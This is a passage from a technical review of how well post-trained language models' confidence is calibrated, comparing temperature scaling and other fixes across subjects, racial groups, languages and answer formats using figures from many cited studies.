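The 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues gives figures for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They mixed questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medicine) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They fitted one temperature for each model on 3,000 of these questions and tested it on 2,000 others. They also tested it on 2,000 harder school science questions from ARC-Challenge, which they had not used for fitting.

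| Model | Mixed test, ECE before | Mixed test, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B), DPO | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Mistral (7B), DPO | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |
| OLMo 2 (7B), DPO | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |

On the mixed test, the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. The remaining error is too large to be noise, since a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of less than 0.03 on 2,000 questions. Pooling the three source datasets can hide error but not add it, so the average error within them must be at least as large.

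The temperature carried over to ARC-Challenge best for Vicuna, where it removed 74% of the error, compared with 44%, 25% and 12% for the three DPO models. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but the only training they mention is tuning on about 125,000 user conversations, which is supervised. The best result in the table may therefore not come from a preference-tuned model.

OLMo 2's remaining error of 0.116 on ARC-Challenge could be overconfidence that the temperature failed to remove or underconfidence that it created. A temperature chosen on harder questions can make a model underconfident on easier ones. OLMo 2 was right on 66% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 62% of the mixed ones, and the other two DPO models improved by 12 to 16 points.

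Xiao and colleagues also asked whether further training could do better. They call a model calibratable if its accuracy is below the threshold described earlier. Above the threshold, no model has zero calibration error, but they prove that some model of the same accuracy has an error of at most twice the gap between that accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, some model that is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0.20 or less.

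Their experiments suggest that the preference-tuned models were calibratable. Light supervised tuning on exam questions cut the Tulu model's ECE on the mixed test to 0.024 and raised accuracy from 62% to 64%. Heavier tuning raised accuracy to 83% but left an ECE of 0.090, even with a penalty for miscalibration. On ARC-Challenge, the lightly tuned Tulu model had an ECE of 0.069, almost the same as with the temperature alone, so in this case the extra training did not transfer any better.

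The threshold is specific to a set of questions, so a model could be below it on the whole mixture and above it in one subject. Nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a given network. Xiao and colleagues found that one temperature leaves substantial error in preference-tuned models, but their main comparison has no subject breakdown, so it does not show which subjects the error affects.

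### Nearly the same confidence on easy and hard tasks

Differences between tasks are easier to see in work that applied no temperature. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) further trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks, one with supervised tuning, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a question against each other. For the first four tasks in the table, confidence is the probability of the chosen answer. For the last three, the model wrote an answer and then gave a probability that it was correct.

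| Task | Error rate at the start | ECE at the start | After supervised tuning | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.156 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.189 | 0.172 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.144 | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.108 | 0.101 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 0.204 | 0.182 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
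| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| TriviaQA | 0.458 | 0.255 | 0.050 | 0.191 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.273 | 0.158 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.123 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 under GRPO and 0.117 under DPO. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. DPO made confidence slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show what preference tuning does to a base model. It does show that supervised tuning on a task can remove most of the miscalibration on that task.

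The first two columns of figures are nearly equal on the first five tasks. This happens when a model's confidence is always close to 1, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is then close to the error rate. Such a model is most overconfident in the domains where it makes the most mistakes. On BoolQ the figures imply an average confidence of about 0.99. Post-trained Gemma 3 (4B) shows the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.154 on BoolQ and 0.357 on HellaSwag and error rates of 0.161 and 0.369.

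As in the earlier example of chemistry and history, one temperature could still calibrate every field if the logits are further apart on easy tasks than on hard ones. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 are nearly equal, but with two options, T = 4 lowers them to 0.76 and 0.91. Xie and colleagues did not report testing whether one temperature is enough.

GLM-4 (9B) was less uneven than Gemma in absolute terms. Its ECE was between 0.016 and 0.037 on BoolQ, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, but 0.086 on AG News. A temperature large enough to help noticeably on AG News might worsen calibration on the other three.

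### A separate temperature for each MMLU subject

One of the largest reported improvements across subjects comes from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, average ECE over MMLU's 57 subjects fell from 23.68% to 8.60%. Their method, DACA, fits a temperature without labelled answers by using the base model's confidence as a guide. They fitted a different temperature for each subject, so the result doesn't show that a single global temperature works across subjects.

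DACA looks for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

$$T^*=\arg\min_{T>0}\sum_{x\in A}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z(x)/T)\bigr)$$

Here z(x) are the post-trained model's logits on question x, and A is the set of questions on which both models choose the same answer. The sum covers only A because disagreements push the temperature too high. Suppose the base model gives one option of a two-option question a probability of 0.6, while the post-trained model prefers the other. No temperature can reverse the order of the options, so the closest match is 0.5 each, which requires an infinite temperature. With more options, a finite temperature can still be best, but disagreements usually still push it too high.

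These disagreements are also evidence that tuning did more than sharpen the models' probabilities. Luo and colleagues found that including them made post-trained models clearly underconfident on the subjects they plotted, so the changes affected more than a few odd questions.

| Post-trained model | Average subject ECE before | After DACA | After a temperature fitted to labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
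| Gemma 3 (12B) | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Yi 1.5 (34B) | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The last column also uses one temperature per subject. It does no better than DACA overall, probably because MMLU averages fewer than 30 validation questions per subject. Luo and colleagues did not compare these results with a global temperature, so the table doesn't show how much the separate temperatures helped.

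Luo and colleagues report only averages over the 57 subjects, so their results don't show how unevenly the remaining error is spread among them. The variation of about 0.4 points given for Gemma's 8.6% is across five wordings of the prompt, not across subjects.

Even those averages may be mostly noise. Across eleven post-trained models, average subject ECE ranged from 13% to 25% before DACA and from 7.8% to 9.9% after it. A perfectly calibrated model would still show about 7% by chance on subjects of MMLU's average size. Since the models all ended just above that level despite starting with such different errors, the measurement probably can't distinguish any remaining miscalibration from noise.

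Larger test sets support this reading. On MedMCQA, with one temperature for the whole medical exam, DACA cut the ECE of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 19.8% to 3.5% and that of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 21.8% to 3.9%. The exam covers anatomy, biochemistry, anaesthesia and other specialties, and calibration errors in different specialties may still cancel out.

The MedMCQA results also help isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Luo and colleagues tested three successive stages of the Tulu model, all built on Llama 3.1 (8B). The final stage is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

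| Training so far | ECE before correction | After DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| Supervised tuning and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| Supervised tuning, DPO and checkable rewards | 25.2% | 6.0% |

DPO added about 10 points of error, and a single temperature removed all but a few points of the total. In this lineage and this field, most of the damage from preference tuning looks like sharpening. The remaining error rose slightly with each stage, which would fit the warning about heavier training, but the increases are too small relative to the variation between data splits to confirm it.

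Xiao and colleagues fitted one temperature to MMLU, medical and science questions together, and a much larger error of 0.113 remained in the Tulu model they tested. One temperature may work less well on a mixture of question sets than on a single exam, but the two studies used different prompts and fitting methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Income predictions by race

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) divided questions by the race of the person described rather than by school subject. They turned US census records into short profiles listing ten facts, such as age, occupation and place of birth, and asked models whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test set had 160,000 people. These profiles don't fully determine income, so a calibrated model should often give a probability well away from 0 and 1.

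Base models tended to give probabilities near 0.5 for almost everyone, while their instruction-tuned versions often gave values near 0 or 1. Llama 3 (70B) was underconfident by 7 points as a base model and overconfident by 22 after tuning. ECE rose with tuning in six of the eight model pairs and fell in Mixtral 8x7B and Yi (34B). The tuned models' training can combine supervised and preference stages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

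Reversing the tuning would not produce calibration here. A temperature that exactly restored the base Llama's probabilities would replace 22 points of overconfidence with 7 points of underconfidence. The temperature that best fits the outcomes would have to reduce confidence by less.

Cruz and colleagues then compared the three largest racial groups in the data. In the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B, Black people received scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. In the tuned Yi (34B), the difference was 0.13. The other models showed no differences this large. Some base models had the opposite bias, scoring Black people too high relative to the other groups.

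A global temperature cannot remove this kind of difference. Suppose two people each have an even chance of a high income, and the model gives one 0.585 and the other 0.415. At T = 2 the scores become 0.543 and 0.457. Raising T further brings them closer, but they meet only when every score in the data is 0.5. The two groups' scores need to shift in opposite directions, whereas a temperature only stretches or shrinks distances from 0.5.

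Cruz and colleagues did not fit a temperature, so nobody knows how much of the 0.17 would remain after fitting one. Only two of the models stood out, so the result is better evidence that post-trained models can have such group differences than that tuning generally causes them.

### A direct test in four domains

*Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) comes closest to answering the question directly. Yan and Guo adapted three sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model to answer Chinese multiple-choice questions in general knowledge, medicine, law and finance. They measured calibration in each domain before and after applying one temperature to the same logits, so every change came from the temperature.

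These models were trained on 13 million questions with labelled answers, rather than on preferences, using the same kind of loss as supervised tuning. All but the smallest also trained on a reward that rises as the model's probabilities approach the labelled answer. Both objectives favour calibration, and the models started out much better calibrated than those in the studies above.

Yan and Guo fitted each temperature by minimizing log loss on 1,993 separate questions. The table gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling. The last row is calculated from the rows above it and gives the average across the four domains, weighted by their number of test questions.

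| Domain | Test questions | 0.8B, T = 1.108 | 2B, T = 1.075 | 4B, T = 1.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions pooled | 304,822 | 1.07 → 0.28 | 1.49 → 0.64 | 1.26 → 0.98 |
| General | 96,922 | 3.03 → 1.69 | 3.01 → 1.93 | 3.25 → 2.89 |
| Medicine | 200,000 | 0.17 → 1.13 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.21 |
| Law | 4,300 | 5.70 → 4.03 | 3.78 → 3.28 | 1.65 → 1.33 |
| Finance | 3,600 | 1.50 → 3.06 | 1.98 → 1.86 | 1.40 → 1.77 |
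| Weighted average of domains | | 1.17 → 1.37 | 1.51 → 0.84 | 1.30 → 1.10 |

In the smallest model, the repair cut pooled ECE by about three quarters, but the average calibration error within domains rose. Calibration on medical questions, for example, got worse, which the pooled figure alone does not show.

The signed gaps show how this happened. Before the repair, the 0.8B model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions, while its average confidence on medical questions matched its accuracy. The temperature lowered its confidence on both, leaving it overconfident by 1.4 points on general questions but underconfident by 1.1 on medical ones. It also became underconfident by 2.0 points on finance. General questions make up 32% of the test and contribute about +0.45 points to the pooled gap, while medical questions make up 66% and contribute about −0.72. These contributions largely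 cancel, and law and finance have too few questions to change the total much.

The 2B model is a counterexample, because the temperature improved calibration in every domain. Flattening reduced its error in both medicine and general knowledge, the two largest domains, which suggests that it was overconfident in both. A global temperature does no harm when the domains err in the same direction and none needs much less flattening than the others. Calibration was still uneven afterward, with an ECE of 1.93% on general questions and 0.24% on medical ones.

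In the 4B model, the temperature was so close to 1 that it changed little. The model remained overconfident by 2.9 points on general questions, which accounts for almost all of its ECE in that domain. In finance, it was already underconfident by 0.4 points, so flattening its probabilities further raised its error there.

Yan and Guo trained a second version of each size that can pick out names and other phrases in a text. Applying one temperature to these versions raised medical ECE at every size, from 0.36% to 1.02% at 0.8B, from 0.25% to 0.49% at 2B, and from 0.16% to 0.90% at 4B. In the 4B version, pooled ECE fell from 0.97% to 0.14%, the lowest of all six models, while the weighted domain average rose slightly from 1.06% to 1.13%.

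The medical results are the most certain, because 200,000 questions reduce the uncertainty in accuracy to about 0.2 points. For general questions the uncertainty is about 1.1 points, far more than expected from the number of questions, because many questions share a source text and models tend to get those right or wrong together. The 1.4 points of overconfidence left in the smallest model are therefore only just distinguishable from zero, while the 2.9 points in the largest model are clearly above it.

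In law and finance the uncertainty is 1.3 to 2 points, so most of the changes there mean little. Rounding alone can cause similar changes. When Yan and Guo merged the 4B model's trained adjustments into its main weights, which should leave the model unchanged apart from rounding, legal ECE rose from 1.33% to 2.02% at the same temperature.

All these errors are small. Few users would notice that a model with 90% confidence is right 91% of the time. The fitted temperatures, between 1.02 and 1.13, are also far below the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues needed. The experiment shows that cancellation happens in a real post-trained model, but not how large the effect would be after preference tuning. When a model needs much more flattening, using one temperature for all domains could leave larger errors in some of them, though it could also work well if tuning sharpened every domain about equally.

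Yan and Guo quote larger errors from an earlier paper, which tested an ordinary Qwen3.5-2B, apparently the post-trained release, without temperature scaling. Its ECE was 29% in medicine, 44% on general questions, 45% in law and 49% in finance. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was between 76% and 87% in all four domains, while its accuracy ranged from 32% to 54%. As with Qwen3 and Gemma 3, confidence varied less than difficulty did.

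A domain that looks fairly well calibrated can also contain large calibration errors. The general domain includes 3,151 questions about a product catalogue, on which the released 4B model had an ECE of 22.6%, about eight times the published figure for the whole domain. Since these are only 3% of the general questions, they add at most about 0.7 points to the domain's ECE. During training, the model's accuracy on them moved between 62% and 78% from one checkpoint to the next.

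### Models that hide their logits

Some commercial services provide the probabilities of the most likely tokens but not the logits, which is enough for a multiple-choice test. Luo and colleagues used these probabilities to calibrate GPT-4o on MedMCQA, again fitting a temperature to a single field, with small base models from other families as guides. ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, depending on the guide, and the best-calibrated base model gave the best result.

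When a service returns only text, evaluators can still record whether a model gives an answer or replies that it does not know. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model did not get right and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. A high rate in law would be a reason to look for overconfidence there, but it is only indirect evidence, because the rate also depends on how hard the questions are and how readily the model declines.

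Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers whenever its confidence is above 0.5 and declines otherwise. On 100 history questions its confidence is always 0.9, so it answers them all and gets 10 wrong. On 100 law questions its confidence is 0.6 on half and 0.3 on the other half, so it answers 50 and gets 20 of them wrong. Its guessing rate, the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, is 10 out of 10 in history and 20 out of 70 in law. The model looks reckless in history and fairly careful in law, although its confidence is exactly right in both.

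A low guessing rate can also hide overconfidence. If a developer trained a model to decline most medical questions as a precaution, its guessing rate in medicine would fall even if it were badly overconfident in the answers it did give. We also cannot tell from guessing rates what a temperature fitted to answer letters would change.

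## Comparisons across languages

Preference data are mostly in English, but the tuned model uses the same weights for every language. Tuning could therefore raise its confidence in Swahili or Tamil without improving its answers in those languages. The XNLI slices in the audits of base models mixed differences in language with differences in kind of text. Most of the studies below use the same questions in each language, which separates the effect of language from that of subject matter.

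### How English tuning could carry over

If tuning sharpens every language equally, a global temperature can undo the sharpening. But suppose tuning pushes confidence on two-option questions to 95% in both English and Swahili, while accuracy stays at 80% in English and 60% in Swahili. Calibrating the model then takes a temperature of 2.1 in English and 7.3 in Swahili. An evaluator who fits the temperature on mostly English data will choose a value near 2.1, which leaves the model about 80% confident in Swahili, where it is right 60% of the time. The mismatch grows if tuning also improves accuracy in English, because some of the added confidence in that language is then justified and the English temperature is even lower.

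This argument depends on confidence staying high in languages where accuracy is poor. If confidence falls as much as accuracy does, or if the model is most overconfident in English, a temperature fitted on English may be about right for those languages or even too high.

### Supervised tuning tested in 42 languages

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on instruction data from high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text. They used only supervised tuning, with no preference stage. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option questions in each of 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, which has about 12,000 questions in each of 29 languages, with up to ten options per question. The table gives averages over languages before and after tuning on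 OpenHermes, one of the three instruction datasets they used.

| Model | GlobalMMLU accuracy | GlobalMMLU ECE | MMLU-ProX accuracy | MMLU-ProX ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.326 → 0.372 | 0.051 → 0.317 | 0.137 → 0.253 | 0.040 → 0.171 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.354 → 0.372 | 0.041 → 0.053 | 0.238 → 0.275 | 0.150 → 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.431 → 0.439 | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.192 → 0.259 | 0.143 → 0.159 |

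Gemma2-2B's results on GlobalMMLU support the concern about overconfidence, since its calibration error (ECE) grew by 27 points and its accuracy by less than 5. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose much less, and Mistral-7B's fell on MMLU-ProX. The choice of tuning data mattered as much as the model. With the Alpaca dataset, Mistral's ECE rose to 0.192 on GlobalMMLU and 0.197 on MMLU-ProX.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data. Their reliability diagrams show confidence rising while accuracy stays the same. The size of this effect also depends on the model. After tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma's ECE in Yoruba rose from 0.068 to 0.240, but Llama's rose only from 0.052 to 0.054, and Mistral's fell slightly.

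The damage wasn't concentrated in low-resource languages either. Gemma's error rose more in English than in Yoruba. The table below shows seven of the 42 languages. The fourth column gives the tuned model's mean confidence, calculated as its accuracy plus its ECE, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. The last column roughly estimates the overconfidence that would remain at T = 2.27, the temperature English needs if the model is equally confident on every question and gives the three other options equal probability.

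| Language | Accuracy after tuning | ECE, base → tuned | Implied confidence | Left at the English temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.529 | 0.032 → 0.311 | 84% | 0 points |
| French | 0.449 | 0.043 → 0.352 | 80% | 5 |
| Chinese | 0.419 | 0.027 → 0.263 | 68% | 1 |
| Ukrainian | 0.388 | 0.051 → 0.395 | 78% | 10 |
| Bengali | 0.332 | 0.069 → 0.373 | 71% | 11 |
| Yoruba | 0.296 | 0.068 → 0.240 | 54% | 7 |
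| Amharic | 0.281 | 0.071 → 0.187 | 47% | 6 |

Confidence fell in the weaker languages, though not enough to match accuracy. Huang and colleagues did not fit a temperature, but by this estimate, the English temperature would remove most of the overconfidence in every language and still be too low for the other six. Confidence varies between real questions, so the exact figures could change considerably.

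### Label smoothing

They tried to prevent the overconfidence during tuning instead. Ordinary supervised tuning asks the model to give the correct token a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes away a small share β of that target and spreads it evenly over all K possible tokens. With β = 0.1 and only four possibilities, the target would be 0.925 for the correct one and 0.025 for each of the others. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

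$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\beta)\,L+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$$

where L is the usual log loss, p is the model's distribution and u gives every token the same probability. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL term stays within log K of the average gap between the highest logit and all the logits. Smoothing therefore penalises wide gaps between logits while the model is learning, whereas a temperature shrinks them afterwards.

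Setting β = 0.1 lowered Gemma's average ECE on GlobalMMLU after tuning on OpenHermes from 0.317 to 0.044, while its accuracy barely changed, from 0.372 to 0.370. Gemma's ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.045 in English and from 0.240 to 0.065 in Yoruba, even though no Yoruba data was used in training. Llama's average ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.032.

Smoothing did not help in every language. When Mistral was trained on Alpaca, smoothing raised its ECE in Amharic from 0.144 to 0.204, and doubling β raised it to 0.321. We also cannot tell whether smoothing leaves languages more evenly calibrated than temperature scaling would without a comparison of the two. Smoothing also changes a supervised loss, whereas RLHF rewards whole answers and has no correct token whose target a developer could smooth.

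### Language still matters after controlling for accuracy

Models are usually less accurate in other languages than in English, which might explain all of the difference in calibration. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested this explanation with 23 base and instruction-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 1,000 questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers measured confidence from answer-letter probabilities, repeated samples, stated percentages and hedging phrases such as "possibly".

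Across models and measures, English had a significantly lower ECE than every other language except French. Terranova and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted ECE from language, model and measure, with and without accuracy. Adding accuracy explained a further 13% of the variation, but language remained a strong predictor (p < 0.000001). If the relation between accuracy and ECE is roughly linear, differences in difficulty account for only part of the gap.

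Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened calibration for answer-letter probabilities and repeated samples, although it made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved calibration for stated confidence, which they attribute to the tuned models' ability to follow instructions and produce the requested format. They did not separate supervised from preference tuning, and they applied no temperature. Their language results average over all the confidence measures, but a temperature on the answer letters corrects only the answer-letter probabilities. For those probabilities alone, the gaps between languages were smaller but consistent.

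### Confident wording in English and Mandarin

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report error rates that look like direct evidence of uneven overconfidence. They asked GPT-4o, a post-trained model, 7,494 exam questions in five languages and told it to express its certainty in words. Native speakers graded the wording as weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

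Rathi and colleagues call this share the overconfidence rate, but it does not measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. Computing that gap requires assigning a probability to "definitely". If "definitely" means 95%, the model is overconfident by 6 points in English and 13 in Mandarin, but if it means 80%, the model is underconfident in both.

The rate also depends on how often the model uses strong words. GPT-4o used them in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, in line with what linguists have found about speakers of the two languages. A model that says "definitely" more often will attach it to more doubtful answers, even if its internal confidence is the same. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions was also 5 points lower in Mandarin. The result matters to readers who trust confident wording, but it doesn't show which temperature Mandarin needs.

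### Temperatures fitted on English

Before chat models became common, researchers compared temperatures fitted on English data with those fitted on target-language data. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) tested both on classifiers. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) found that a temperature fitted on 3,000 sentences in seven languages worked better than one fitted on 10,600 English sentences. The multilingual temperature also improved calibration in Swahili and Korean, which were not in the fitting set. These experiments used older models, such as mBERT and mT5, that had not been preference-tuned.

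*XDecideBench* (2026) is one of two recent studies of decision models, which developers tune to return a probability for each option so that software can act on it. It also tested the general-purpose models they are built on. When Qwen3.8-27B sorted voice-assistant requests by intent, its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.132 to 0.199 across twelve languages. A single temperature fitted on English reduced that range to 0.029 to 0.088. Most of the miscalibration was therefore common to all the languages, though after this correction the worst-calibrated language had about three times the ECE of the best.

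*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison, testing 25 decision models in 14 languages on tasks from exam questions to detecting harmful requests. On matched questions, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower in other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Swahili, accuracy was 7.3 points lower and confidence was 3.9 points lower. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil.

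They then fitted temperatures on 500 labelled questions, either in English or in the language under test. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over the 13 other languages except in the rows for single languages.

| Models or language | No correction | English temperature | Own-language temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 models | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.92 |
| 13 built on Gemma 4 | 3.97 | 3.02 | 2.44 |
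| 8 built on Qwen3.8 | 4.57 | 3.07 | 2.41 |
| 2 built on Qwen3.5 | 4.84 | 13.58 | 8.89 |
| 2 combining Gemma and Qwen | 2.27 | 2.57 | 2.13 |
| Tamil, all models | 4.98 | 3.88 | 2.73 |
| Swahili, all models | 4.26 | 3.61 | 3.11 |

The two Qwen3.5 models distort the overall average. Their error rose even with a separate temperature for each language, so a different temperature could not have fixed this. Without these models, the English temperature lowers the average error from 4.0 to 3.0, and a separate temperature for each language lowers it to 2.4. Using English data alone therefore gave about three-fifths of the reduction possible with separate temperatures.

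The remaining error is in the opposite direction from what the argument about English tuning predicts. Outside English, the models were overconfident by 2.7 points before correction. The English temperature left them underconfident by 2.1 points, so it was too high on average. The models' English answers had a larger ECE before correction, at 5.2%, and so needed more flattening. Du and colleagues do not explain why this happened even though confidence lagged behind accuracy on the matched questions. The two calculations weight the data differently, since the matched comparison gives each benchmark equal weight and the temperature test pools a language's questions.

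The effect of English tuning was also tested directly, by giving three general-purpose models supervised tuning on 24,000 English decision questions. Before tuning, the models were 2.5 to 3.0 points more overconfident in other languages than in English. Afterwards, the difference was 0.9 to 2.1 points. It narrowed clearly for the two Qwen models, but the change for Gemma 4 was within the noise. English-only tuning can therefore make calibration more even across languages, at least when the tuning rewards accurate probabilities on similar tasks.

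Fitting a separate temperature for each language requires labeled questions in that language. With 50 per language, average ECE was 4.14%, slightly worse than with no correction. With 100, it was 3.53%, better than with the English temperature. Even a perfect temperature would not improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which was worse in Tamil than in English. To reach 95% accuracy, the software could accept only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with about 85% in English.

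The source of the translations affects all such measurements. In Vietnamese, the models were overconfident by 8.2 points on human-translated XNLI questions and by 2.4 points on the same questions translated by a language model. A temperature fitted on machine-translated questions could therefore be too low for text that Vietnamese speakers write.

### One temperature for pooled languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, come closest to running the experiment that would answer this question. They fitted a single temperature on questions pooled from many languages and computed ECE within each language before averaging, so errors in different languages could not cancel. Of their two main models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was preference-tuned mostly in English, and Aya Expanse 8B was a post-trained model built for many languages.

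On a translated version of MMLU in 15 languages, the pooled temperature cut Aya's average ECE from 24.4% to 15.4%. Aya was overconfident in English and in the other languages, so flattening its probabilities helped. A more flexible curve shared by all the languages reduced the error to 9.2%. Of the 15 points of error that the temperature left, a shared correction with a different shape could therefore remove at least 6, and those 6 are not evidence that languages need separate corrections.

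The global temperature raised Llama's average ECE slightly, from 22.4% to 23.4%. Before correction, Llama's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. This gap is weaker evidence against a global temperature than its size suggests, because Llama was mostly underconfident outside English. In Japanese, for example, its mean confidence was 24% and its accuracy was 43%.

That confidence figure is below 25%, which is impossible for the highest of four probabilities that add up to one, so some of the probability must have gone to tokens other than the answer letters. In Chinese, Llama's accuracy was 23%, worse than guessing, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 49% for the base version on a similar test. Llama probably often failed to answer in the expected format outside English. Its low confidence may partly reflect that failure rather than doubt about the answer, and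 rescaling the four letters' probabilities to add up to one might have given a different result.

Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting each language separately. For each one, they chose several of the network's later layers, took confidence from those instead of only the last layer, and then fitted a temperature. Average ECE fell to 4.9% for Aya and 4.3% for Llama. With about 1,000 test questions per language, chance could produce much of the remaining error. Because the layers and the temperature changed together, the gain from separate temperatures alone is unknown.

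No study here compares a base model with its preference-tuned version in each language after applying one temperature. Zhou and colleagues used a preference-tuned model but reported only averages after the correction, so their results do not show which languages remained overconfident. Given the results for the supervised models, a global temperature would probably leave unequal errors across languages after preference tuning too. Outside English, those errors may not be overconfidence, since the English temperature appears too low for Gemma2-2B but was too high for most of the decision models' other languages. A developer would have to measure the signed gap in each language, and the decision-model results suggest that a few hundred labelled questions per language are enough to correct it.

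## Comparisons across question types and answer formats

An evaluator can ask the same legal question with four lettered options, as a true-or-false judgement on one proposed answer, or with no options. The model's knowledge does not change, but the evaluator reads its confidence from different tokens, which have different logits. A temperature fitted in one format will suit another only if both sets of logits need the same amount of flattening. This can happen, as with the early RLHF model that needed T = 2.5 on three evaluations, but later tests give several examples where the amounts differ.

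### From a few options to 150

Some decision models come with a stored temperature that their developers fitted, which can be tested directly. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports results for three such models. The workflow questions, such as whether to pay an invoice, have two to five options. Four social-science tasks have two to six, and a virtual-assistant task has 150, each an intent that a request might express. The three models had supervised tuning on labelled decisions, so the results do not concern preference tuning. The table gives ECE at T = 1, at the stored temperature and, for the assistant task, at a temperature fitted to that task.

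| Model | Stored temperature | Workflow | Social science, pooled | 150 intents | 150 intents, own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 2.35 | 0.161 → 0.060 | 0.290 → 0.125 | 0.090 → 0.254 | 0.087 |
| Kev-9B | 2.30 | 0.092 → 0.087 | 0.295 → 0.138 | 0.051 → 0.377 | 0.046 |
| decider-2b | 1.30 | 0.139 → 0.094 | 0.272 → 0.232 | 0.035 → 0.035 | 0.025 |

The stored temperatures improved calibration on tasks with few options, but both Kev temperatures made it much worse on the intent task, which has 150. Kev-9B chose the right intent 85% of the time, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so it could be overconfident by at most 15 points on average. Its calibration error of 0.377 must therefore be mostly underconfidence, with a mean confidence of about 47%.

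The arithmetic of the softmax explains much of this. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest equally among the other options. With two options, T = 2.3 lowers the 0.90 to 0.72. With 150 options, the same temperature lowers it to 0.13, because each of the 149 wrong options gains a little. Real models concentrate the remaining probability on a few plausible options, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. Rafe and Das tested Kev-9B on the same requests with 5, 20, 50 and 150 options, and its calibration error rose with the number of options.

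On the workflow questions, they fitted a separate temperature for each of three question types: yes-or-no questions, choices among named options, and ratings on an ordered scale. Across eight decision models, ECE ranged from 0.033 to 0.279 before the fitting and from 0.026 to 0.070 after it. They did not try a single temperature for all three types, so the gain from separating them is unknown.

Temperature scaling is also a problem for ratings because it ignores the order of the levels. If a model gives levels 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.001, 0.009, 0.04, 0.80 and 0.15, its uncertainty is mostly between 4 and 5. At T = 3, the top probability falls to 0.44, but the probability of level 1 also rises from 0.001 to almost 0.05. ECE for the top answer does not measure the increase at level 1.

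### Nearly constant confidence in a chat model

Rafe and Das also tested ordinary post-trained chat models, which are closer to the preference-tuned case. They read each model's confidence from the probabilities of the option labels. The results for Gemma-4-31B are below, with implied confidence again calculated as accuracy plus ECE.

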